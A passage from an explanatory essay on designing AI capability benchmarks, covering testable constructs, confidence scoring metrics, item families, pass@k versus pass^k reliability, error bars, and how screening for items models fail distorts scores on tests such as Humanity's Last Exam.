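Changing one thing at a time helps to locate the cause of a failure. If the model succeeds when the designer describes every mug in words, it probably failed before because it misread the image. If it still fails when asked only to count the mugs, the steam was not the cause. When the model books the old time, the booking company can rerun the conversation and ask the model to state the customer's current request before it books. A model that states the new time but still books the old one has a different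 problem from a model that missed the change.

For a company with a product, the product's failures are usually the best place to start, because they show which errors do harm. A list of abilities like DeepMind's can then help the designer name the suspected ability and identify similar ones that the test must rule out. CHC is most useful as a source of human tests, as long as the designer checks that a model can't pass them without the ability they are meant to measure.

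### Setting the boundaries

Wherever the ability's name comes from, the designer should be able to say what the ability lets a system do, what it excludes, which observable behaviour would count as evidence of it, and which simpler strategy could produce the same behaviour. The table gives these details for narrow versions of common sense and flexibility.

| | Common sense about everyday objects | Flexibility when a customer changes a request |
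|---|---|---|
| What it lets a system do | Predict what happens when someone drops, tips or moves ordinary things | Carry out the customer's latest decision |
| What it excludes | Physics formulas, specialist facts, reading pictures | Recalling very long conversations, guessing unspoken wishes |
| What counts as evidence | Correct predictions that change when a relevant detail changes | A booking that matches the latest decision, with no needless questions |
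| A cheaper strategy | Recalling the answer to a similar riddle | Booking whichever time the customer mentioned last |

The last row matters most, because it tells the designer which items to write. In one item, a customer books for seven o'clock, asks whether eight is free and then keeps the original booking. A model that always books the last time mentioned will fail it. For common sense, suppose someone puts a coin in an envelope, turns the envelope upside down over a sofa and then posts it. The coin is on the sofa if the envelope was open, and in the post if it was sealed. A model that puts the coin on the sofa in both cases isn't following what happens to it.

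Tools can also give a model an easier way to pass a test without using the ability being tested. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test about historical events. If the model can search the internet, the test measures how well it searches. That may be fine for a company that will deploy the model with a search engine, but "memory" is the wrong name for the score.

Some terms can't be turned into something testable. Burnell and colleagues left creativity off their list because people disagree about what counts as good, especially when something is new, and because novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They kept some of the abilities that creativity draws on, such as flexibility and knowledge of the world.

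### From "self-awareness" to a testable construct

"Self-awareness" can mean consciousness, knowledge of one's own habits, or noticing a mistake while making it. Burnell and colleagues' entry on metacognition leaves out consciousness and divides the rest into knowledge of one's own abilities, monitoring of one's own thinking, and control, which means using the other two to adjust one's approach. Even monitoring covers several things, so a workable construct would be narrower, such as a model's ability to tell, after giving an answer, how likely that answer is to be wrong.

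This ability would let the booking company have people check only the doubtful requests. It does not include being right, since a model that often errs could still identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. It also does not include acting on the error. In one Turn Bench game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five turns on a farm that could no longer be finished in time and wrote that this had been a critical mistake. It then kept building and gave as its reason, "I must finish what I started". The model identified the error but did not act on it, so a single score for both abilities would have hidden which one failed.

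Finding other people's mistakes is also outside the construct. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) divides confidence behaviour into five tasks, two of which require the model to find errors in arguments or solutions supplied by someone else. A model could do both perfectly without being able to judge how reliable its own answers are.

The most direct evidence is the model's stated confidence in an answer, such as "80%", which the tester compares with whether the answer was right. The easiest way for a model to fake the ability is to learn its average accuracy and state that number every time. How well a test resists this depends on how the tester scores the stated confidences.

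### Three ways of scoring confidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. To calculate the expected calibration error, the tester groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

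calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score, developed to judge weather forecasts, can be calculated without grouping answers. If p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, so lower is better. It rewards honesty because, when an answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected score, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², is lowest when p = q. For example, if the true chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

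The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. If a tester accepts only answers above some confidence threshold, lowering the threshold lets in more right answers but also more wrong ones. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than a coin toss.

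Two hypothetical models answer the same ten questions. Both get the same eight right and the other two wrong, but they state different levels of confidence.

| Answers | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 right | 85% | 95% |
| 1 wrong | 85% | 90% |
| 4 right | 75% | 95% |
| 1 wrong | 75% | 90% |

Model A looks sensible. Its average confidence is 80%, and it gets 80% right. Its confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points in each of its two groups, so its calibration error is 0.05. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.15² + 0.85² + 4 × 0.25² + 0.75²) ÷ 10, or 0.163.

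The AUROC compares each of the eight right answers with each of the two wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in four pairs, the wrong answer in four, and the other eight are ties, each counted as half. The AUROC is therefore (4 + 8 × ½) ÷ 16 = 0.5, so Model A's confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Model B is badly overconfident. Its average confidence is 94%, and it assigns 90% confidence to answers that are always wrong. But it assigns every right answer a higher confidence than any wrong one.

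| | Model A | Model B | A model that always states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The model that always states 80% scores best on both calibration error and Brier score, although its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Only the AUROC shows that Model B is the one with the ability being tested. If the company has people check the five answers that Model A is least sure of, they find one of the two errors, the same number they would expect to find by checking five at random. With Model B, they find both errors by checking only the two answers it is least sure of.

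*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) draws the same distinction between poor calibration, which leads users to misread a confidence score, and zero sensitivity, which makes the score useless. Miscalibration is also easier to fix. The company could use a separate set of questions to learn that Model B's "90%" means "almost certainly wrong" and adjust the scores accordingly. Adjusting Model A's scores wouldn't help, because it is right just as often when it reports 75% as when it reports 85%.

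Calibration still matters when someone acts on the number itself. Given the costs of checks and mistakes, the booking company should check any request with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If it took Model B's numbers literally, it would check all ten.

Calibration error depends on how answers are grouped. Testers often use bands ten percentage points wide, which would put all of Model B's answers in one band and cut its error from 0.22 to 0.14. The AUROC is very noisy when there are few wrong answers. If confidence is uninformative, the standard deviation of the AUROC is about √((m + n + 1) ÷ (12mn)) for m right and n wrong answers. That is 0.24 for eight right and two wrong answers, so a real test with ten items would show almost nothing. With 100 of each, it is 0.04.

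The choice of items can inflate the AUROC as well. If half the questions are trivial and half are impossible, a model needs little self-knowledge to be more confident about the ones it gets right. Psychologists try to correct for task performance with a ratio called meta-d′/d′, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. d′ measures how well someone tells the possible answers apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that would account for how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means their confidence reflects all the information behind their answers.

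Asking a model to state its confidence as a number also doesn't show whether it would act on that number. The Turn Bench account suggests betting games instead. For example, a model might win $1 for a right answer, lose $3 for a wrong one and get nothing for passing. If p is the probability that its answer is right, answering is worth p − 3(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. A tester can vary the loss and estimate the model's confidence from when it passes. This assumes the model acts to maximise its average winnings, so a model biased against passing would look overconfident.

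### What recent studies found

Results for real models are mixed and depend heavily on how testers ask. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models can give well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions but are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them. Training specifically for this ability looks more promising. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), one model had an AUROC of 0.601 before such training, and all the trained models reached about 0.75.

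Oliveira's study shows how much the choice of task can matter. It tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with 69 people. One task had 24 questions, such as how many subway stations New York has, and asked for confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence tracked its accuracy on this task as well as any model's, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.80). Another task had twelve factual questions and asked for confidence from 0 to 100. Flash answered eight correctly, but gave a confidence of 100 for eleven of its answers and 95 for the other. A company that had people check only the answers with confidence below 80 would have missed all four of Flash's mistakes.

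Those twelve answers give a Brier score of about 0.33, while stating 67% every time would have given 0.22. Oliveira's own scoring also deducts up to 30 points out of 100 from a model whose confidence barely varies, so repeating one number is no longer an easy way to score well. But Oliveira set the thresholds for these deductions after seeing the data. The gap between Flash's scores on the two tasks was 47 points with these thresholds, and would be anywhere from 30 to 56 with other plausible ones.

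The cause of the gap is unclear because the two tasks differed in both their questions and their confidence scales. Twelve items is also a very small sample, and the automatic marker rejected a correct list of Nobel laureates because Flash had included a middle initial. Such errors make a model look more overconfident than it is. None of the five tasks met both of Oliveira's standards for reliability, so the study is stronger evidence that a model's confidence can be useless in one format than it is that Flash lacks a general ability.

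Moran and Whiting looked for another shortcut, judging how hard a question is for language models in general. They gave 20 models between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks covering factual knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models had to say yes or no to whether they could answer correctly, for example without seeing a helpful passage. They then compared the models in pairs. If both models in a pair know their own abilities, one that says it can answer a question should do better on it than one that says it can't.

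The more confident model did better only slightly more often than chance, and this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard, and differed mainly in how easy a question had to be before they said yes. Claude's confidence predicted Gemini's performance about as well as it predicted Claude's own. When the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance mostly disappeared.

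The researchers found that mathematics looked like an exception because reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting exclude such attempts because they define the ability as judging one's capabilities without using them. The booking company has no reason to exclude them, since its model will already have produced an answer and can check it.

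A yes or no is a crude measure of confidence, and most of the questions were about whether the model would be able to do something, before it had tried. The study therefore doesn't settle whether models can judge a finished answer, but it does suggest a useful control: testing how well a second model's confidence predicts the first model's errors. If it predicts them as well as the first model's own confidence does, that confidence probably reflects the difficulty of the questions and not the model's knowledge of itself. Such confidence may be good enough for deciding which bookings a person should check, but it won't help a company decide which of two models to trust with a particular booking.

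## Writing simple items in families and scoring consistency

With a definition in hand, the designer can start writing items, each of which should need the ability and as little else as possible.

It helps to list everything a model has to do to answer correctly. Suppose the booking company writes, "A customer books a table for four at 7:00, then asks to come 45 minutes later with half as many people again. What should the booking say?" The model has to notice that the request has changed, but it also has to add 45 minutes to 7:00 and work out that the party is now six. A better item is, "A customer books a table for 7:00, then asks to move it to 8:00. What time should the booking be for?" Real customers ask for several things at once, so the company should also test the model on complete conversations to measure how often it fails, and use the simple items to help explain those failures.

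An item that looks simple can test several abilities at once. One public item from Humanity's First Exam shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". Kelly and colleagues classify this item as colour identification, but the model also has to read the words, find the third letter of each and keep the colours in order. A designer who wants to know whether colour is the problem could show five separate letters and ask only for their colours.

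Even a clean item proves little by itself. A model that fails it may be reacting to an unusual word, a particular number or the position of an object in a picture. A model that passes may have seen the item during training or guessed. If the plausible answers to a counting question are 3, 4, 5 and 6, a random guess among them is right a quarter of the time.

### From one item to a family

The usual remedy is an item family, which consists of a seed item and close variants that need the same ability. Designers mostly vary the wording, the values, the distractors (details that don't affect the answer) or the layout. The booking company could build this family:

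| Change | Booking item | If the model fails only this one |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | Books for 7:00, then asks to move it to 8:00 | The exact times or phrasing may be the cause |
| Wording | "8:00 would suit us better, so let's do that" | It may respond only to words like "move" |
| Values | Books for 8:30, then asks to move it to 6:15 | It may expect people to move bookings later, not earlier |
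| Distractor | Adds that last year they came at 9:00 | It may book the last time mentioned |
| Layout | Asks for the change in a second message, after a question about parking | It may lose track between messages |

A variant can accidentally test an additional ability. For example, rewording a request as "Could you push it back an hour?" also requires the model to calculate the new time.

*GSM-Symbolic*, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, showed how to make variants in bulk. The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks, which a computer filled in to make 50 versions of each problem. Models' scores varied from one set of versions to another, and fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did. The researchers also tried adding remarks that sound relevant but aren't.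 One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65%.

Those models are long out of date, but templates are still an easy way to produce variants whose answers a computer can work out. The designer has to watch for changes in difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 84 takes the same reasoning as multiplying 6 by 7, but the arithmetic is harder, and that alone may explain a lower score on the new numbers.

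In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of questions from GSM8K and three other benchmarks. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the questions and discarded any rewrite that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini and a second language model then checked that the meaning had not changed. Thirteen models answered the questions with randomness turned off, so that differences between a model's answers to different versions of a question would come from the wording and not from chance.

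All thirteen models' GSM8K scores fell when the researchers averaged over the different wordings, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. But it scored 93.6% when the researchers took its most common answer to each question, so usually only a minority of the wordings caused errors. A score could also stay about the same while many answers changed. GPT-3.5's most common answers scored 1.5 points higher than its answers to the original questions, although the two differed on 12.7% of the questions.

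Some of the loss may come from faulty rewrites. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 0.6B, a tiny model that is far worse at mathematics, lost almost the same amount (4.3 and 4.4 points), as one would expect if a few percent of the rewrites no longer matched their answers. When people judged whether about 1,250 pairs of questions asked the same thing, agreement was between 92% and 98%, so an error rate of a few percent is possible. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check did not change their conclusions. Still, a designer with a few dozen families should have someone read every variant.

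### Humanity's First Exam

Rewording a question and repeating it unchanged test different kinds of consistency. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, does both and includes pictures as well as text.

Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social media posts about models failing at easy tasks in five areas: logic, vision, arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with a false premise. They expanded this collection into a pilot set of 500 items, using public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. The five areas were too broad because a single item often mixed several skills, so they labelled the skills in each item and grouped them into 23 narrower categories, such as basic arithmetic, cause and effect, and manipulating symbols strictly by rule.

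Next they wrote new seed items for each skill. Each seed had to target a single skill, be easy to explain, be solvable without expertise, and be surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. In all, 321 seeds met these requirements.

The demand for surprise, which the researchers call "shock value", makes the test easy to understand but has little to do with measurement. It favours absurd mistakes over dull ones that may do more harm in practice, such as writing a date in the wrong format.

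The finished test has 136 families covering 20 of the 23 skills, with analogies among the three left out. Each family has a seed and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, for a total of 544 items. Pictures appear in 79 families, and the other 57 are text only. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the items are not quite trivial for people.

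Eighteen models answered every item six times, without web search or code execution. The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model gets all 16 answers right, four for each of the four items. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of answers right on a single try and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. The five best models averaged 85.8%, and the lowest of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

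Family pass@4, the corresponding score for the capability ceiling, measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. The top five models all scored 100%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the family reliability gap. It ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model.

Being right at least once is weak evidence of an ability when an item has few plausible answers. A model that can't count the coffee mugs and picks at random from five likely numbers has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four tries (1 − 0.8^4). The leading models' perfect ceiling scores therefore don't necessarily show that they have all the abilities on the test and merely use them inconsistently.

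Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Visual errors were common partly because 58% of the test's items include a picture. Even so, these figures imply that models were about twice as likely to be wrong on an item with a picture as on one without.

Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. One likely explanation is that when a model misreads a picture, it reasons from false information, however long it takes. Scores on text and symbols therefore depend more on the reasoning setting, which is a good reason for testers to report that setting.

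### Random slips and blind spots

Models with the same average score can fail in very different ways. For example, three hypothetical models could each answer 97% of items correctly on a test whose items come in families of four.

| | Slips at random on 3% of answers | Always fails 3% of families | Always fails one variant in 12% of families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try (pass@1) | 97% | 97% | 97% |
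| Right at least once in four tries (pass@4) | almost 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Right four times out of four (pass^4) | 88.5% | 97% | 97% |
| All 16 answers in a family right (family pass^4) | 61% | 97% | 88% |

The model that makes random mistakes has the ability but doesn't use it reliably. It has the lowest pass^4 and family pass^4, but it is the easiest to fix. If the company asks it each question three times and takes the majority answer, its error rate falls from 3% to about 0.3%.

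Asking again won't help the model that always fails certain families. It probably lacks something those families need, though the designer should also check the answer key, because a wrong key produces the same pattern. The model's failures are at least predictable, so if it always mishandles customers who ask to move a booking earlier, the company can send those customers to a person.

A model that always fails one variant and passes the others can do the task, but something about that variant's wording or layout makes it fail. Rewording the question may help. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered at least one wording of a question correctly, and that having a model paraphrase the question first corrected some of its wrong answers.

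To estimate these scores from real runs, a tester runs each item n times and counts the number of correct answers, c. C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimates for one item are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of choices of k runs in which every run failed. The pass^k formula gives the share in which every run succeeded. The tester then averages each score over all the items.

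Suppose a model gets an item right in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include a success. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, and here it gives (5/6)^4, or 48%.

The tester can score a family by multiplying the pass^4 estimates of its four items. This is the natural way to get a score for four runs when each item is run six times, as in Humanity's First Exam. A model that makes a single mistake in a family's 24 runs scores 33% for that family.

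An all-or-nothing score also depends on family size. The model that gets 3% of answers wrong passes 61% of families with four items but would pass only 38% of families with eight. Scores are therefore not comparable between tests that use different numbers of variants or runs.

A tester can use these patterns to see that Astra's mistakes clearly cluster in certain families. If its errors were random slips, Astra would pass about 70% of the families (0.978^16). If it always failed whole families and made no other mistakes, it would pass 97.8%. It actually passes 92.4%. When Astra fails a family, it gets an average of 4.6 of the 16 answers wrong (0.022 × 16 ÷ 0.076), compared with 1.2 if its errors were random.

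A tester can't tell from these two scores whether Astra tends to fail one variant every time or all four variants some of the time. Pass^4 for single items would help, because it would be about 98% if Astra always failed the same variant and about 94% if its errors were spread evenly over the four variants of the families it fails. A tester should therefore report pass@1, pass^4 and family pass^4 together.

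The gap between pass@k and pass^k also appears in longer tasks. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tests AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, on jobs such as airline customer service. It found a substantial gap for every model. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy climbed steadily but reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on open-ended tasks. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. A tester should allow for this, since two runs can order their steps differently and still make the same correct booking.

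### How many runs are enough

Four correct answers in a row are weak evidence of a model's error rate on a single item. The equation that gave the booking company its 119 requests, (1 − e)^n = 5%, can also be solved for e to find the highest error rate that is still plausible after n runs without an error. For more than about 20 runs, this rate is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate |
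|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model can get all 16 answers in a family right and still have an error rate of 17% on that family. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 answers without a mistake.

The answers shouldn't all be to the same item. Three hundred clean runs of the item about moving from 7:00 to 8:00 would show that the model handles that item, but not that it can cope with a customer who mentions last year's visit. Suppose the company collects 480 answers, and the model always fails 3% of families. With 20 families of four items and six runs of each item, the test has only a 46% chance of including at least one family the model fails. With 120 families of four items and one run of each item, the chance is 97%.

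However, a single run can't show whether a mistake is a slip or a blind spot. A sensible compromise is to run every item once and then rerun the families in which the model made a mistake. The reruns are useful for diagnosis, but the company shouldn't use them to calculate pass^4 for the whole test, because the model may also slip on families that the company didn't rerun.

The tester should run the model with the same settings as the finished product. With randomness turned off, a model usually repeats its answer, so pass^4 is almost equal to pass@1 and repeated runs add very little information. Variants still show whether the answer depends on the wording.

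### Error bars for related items

Variants and repeated runs also make it easy to overstate how precise a score is. For a score p based on N independent answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as independent. For a score of 97% on a test the size of Humanity's First Exam, the margins are:

| What the tester treats as independent | N | Margin of error |
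|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 3,264 | ±0.6 points |
| Every item | 544 | ±1.4 points |
| Every family | 136 | ±2.9 points |

If a model's errors are completely random, every answer is new evidence and the smallest margin is correct. But if it gets every family either all right or all wrong, the 24 answers in a family carry no more information than one, and the smallest margin is almost five times too narrow. Astra's errors cluster by family, though not completely, so its true margin should be between these extremes.

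The tester doesn't have to know in advance how strongly the errors cluster. Rojas reports that Kelly and colleagues used a family-clustered bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. For each resample, a computer draws 136 families at random from the original 136, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the variants and runs of each family drawn and calculates the score for the new set. The middle 95% of the 10,000 scores gives the range. Drawing individual answers instead would break up the families and make the range too narrow.

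The bootstrap fails when a model gets a perfect score, because every resample is also perfect and the margin comes out as zero. The 3/n rule, where n is the number of families, works better in this case. By this rule, a model that solves all 136 families could still fail about 2% of similar ones.

By the simple formula, the margin around Astra's family pass^4 is at most about 4.5 points. Gemini 4 Carbon is 6.8 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but the margin on that difference could be as large as 10 points if the two scores came from separate sets of families. Because both models answered the same items, a tester can estimate the margin more accurately by calculating the difference between their scores in each resample. If both models tend to fail on the same families, the margin will be narrower, perhaps by enough to distinguish the two scores.

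Scores for individual skills are much less certain. Humanity's First Exam has four families for common sense about the physical world and two for cause and effect. If a model passes all four common-sense families, we can be 95% confident only that it would fail no more than 53% of similar families. A company that wants a margin of two points around a score near 97% should plan for about 280 families per ability, because the answers within a family may be all correct or all wrong.

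## Selecting items that models fail, and what the score then means

A good model will get nearly all of those 280 families right, so most of the money goes to confirming what the company already suspected. Many designers avoid this expense by keeping only items that at least one current model got wrong. This makes the test shorter and harder, but it also changes what the score means.

The case for screening for items that models fail is that ordinary items often reveal very little. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a trial in which three models answered 30 random questions from each of several benchmarks, ten times each. On 28 of the 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge, each model was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Questions like these can't show the small changes in reliability that the study was designed to detect. A set of hard mathematics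 problems was much more useful, with mixed results on 21 of 30. Screening also postpones saturation, the point at which the top models score so high that a test no longer separates them.

### From 97.9% to 83% without any change in the model

Suppose a designer writes 1,000 items. A model gets 900 of them right 99.9% of the time and the other 100 right 80% of the time, so its average accuracy is 97.9%. On one run through the pool, it makes about 21 mistakes, 20 of them on the 100 hard items.

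The designer now runs every item 20 times and keeps those that get at least one wrong answer. Humanity's First Exam also used 20 runs per item, four from each of five models. If an item has success rate p, the designer keeps it with probability 1 − p^20.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.9% | 80% | 97.9% |
| Items written | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of surviving | 2.0% | 98.8% | 11.7% |
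| Items kept | 18 | 99 | 117 |

The model averages about 83% on the 117 remaining items. Its error rate rose from 2.1% to 17% because hard items, which were a tenth of the pool, are now 85% of the test.

That 17% is the failure rate on the screened items, not in ordinary use. If the booking company's requests resemble the original pool, unreviewed mistakes at $40 each cost about $0.84 per request. A review costs $1, so the company should let the model work alone. If it assumed a 17% error rate, it would expect mistakes to cost $6.80 per request and would keep paying for reviewers it doesn't need.

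Tests built from "items that a model failed" can also differ considerably in difficulty depending on how many tries the model had. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses the same kind of filter, with four tries, to choose training material. An item that the model gets right 99% of the time has a 3.9% chance of passing that filter, and an item at 90% has a 34.4% chance. With 20 tries, these chances rise to 18% and 88%.

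Screening runs should never count towards the score. If the designer had run each item in the pool only once and kept those the model failed, about 21 items would have remained. The model would have scored 0% on them in that run, because they were selected for its failures, and about 81% in the next run.

### The models that do the screening look worse

Now suppose there are three models, each of which scores 99% on a pool of 1,000 items. Each model has 50 weak items, which it gets right 80% of the time, and it always gets the other 950 right. The second model comes from the same developer as the first and shares 40 of the first model's weak items. The third comes from another company and shares 10 of them.

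If the designer screens with the first model, the test keeps nearly all of that model's 50 weak items and no others. On those items, the first model scores 80%, the related model 84% and the unrelated model 96%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for this effect in 18 language models and four datasets. They used each model in turn as the filter, by training simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and removing the questions that the classifiers got right. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter came from the same pretrained model, and none rose. The strongest filters also reordered the models overall. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter, and guessing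 would score 33%. The models' scores were then so close that a few answers could change their order.

Those models are very old, and this filter is harsher than asking a model and keeping what it gets wrong. But a 2026 experiment shows that a filter can still be specific to one model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tried to remove questions that a model can answer from the options alone, starting with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov dropped every question for which it picked the right option at least five times. On the 8,128 questions left, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question text, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the screening, scored 51.5% under the same condition. Haiku's low score was mostly a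 product of the selection, so it was not evidence that GPT-5.6 would also fail without the question text.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The best-known test built this way is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions, partly for a share of a $500,000 prize pool. Before a writer could submit a question, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted it, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted it if it had no pictures. A short-answer question could be submitted only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question was allowed one correct answer, since that might be a lucky guess.

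*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) logged more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve their questions, and organisers and experts chose the final set in a second round of review. But the reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines, and the designers didn't expect them to verify the full solution. The instructions published with the paper's first version let reviewers skip checking an answer if it would take more than five minutes.

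When the four main screening models took the finished test, they scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). The designers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the few correct answers to chance variation between runs, and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. A new model as good as o1 could also have scored higher than o1, because nobody had removed the questions that the new model could answer.

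### Wrong answer keys survive

A model that answers correctly still fails an item if the answer key is wrong, so screening keeps nearly all such items. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have wrong keys. All 20 survive, alongside about 114 sound items, so the share of faulty items rises from 2% to 15%. The model's average on the test falls from 83% to 71%. Screening with better models makes this worse, because they remove more of the sound items but none of the faulty ones. Screening also favors ambiguous items in the same way. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

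Humanity's Last Exam seems to have had this problem. Before the release, the organisers had students from leading American universities solve 200 of the questions in full. They removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault the students found, then repeated the exercise with another 200, which gave a final estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions estimated that experts disagree with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

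Reviewers may disagree even when an answer is correct. The organisers describe cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that was essential to confirming an answer. This is a fair defence of using several reviewers, but it also shows how hard the answers are to check.

The most thorough audit is Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts. It passed 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many corrections changed only the written explanation, which isn't scored, so these counts don't show that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The score changes are more informative. Models gained about 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. These gains imply that such questions make up about a quarter of the test.

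The auditors were not entirely independent. Some of them belong to the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, two of which were tested. They also used models' answers to flag suspicious questions and propose corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but if they gave the models' answers too much weight, scores on the corrected test would be too high.

Wrong answer keys account for a larger share of errors as models improve. The top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is 54.8%. If 15.4% of the keys really are wrong and the leading model loses all of those questions, they account for about a third of its errors. For a model that scores 80%, they would account for about three-quarters.

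### What the designers can say in reply

Designers can answer that they want to find weaknesses and compare models on them, not estimate how often models fail. A test full of items that every model passes would not reveal weaknesses or differences between models.

Selecting items that models fail is a good way to find weaknesses. If a model fails an item again on fresh runs, and someone has checked the answer key, the weakness is real no matter how the designer found it. But the score on the selected items can't measure how much that weakness matters in practice.

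The evidence is mixed on whether such scores are reliable for comparing models. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports that the ranking of models on a social bias test hardly changed when its designers varied how strongly a question had to provoke biased answers to be kept. The seven models for which Zhai and colleagues give full results also finished in the same order before and after the corrections, although GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the corrected questions alone. But Phang and colleagues' rankings depended heavily on which model did the filtering.

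A ranking is therefore most trustworthy when it excludes the screening models and their close relatives and the scores are well spread out. Comparing a screening model with its successor is riskier. The successor will usually appear to have improved more than it did, because the designer chose items that the earlier model got wrong.

### Remedies and what they cost

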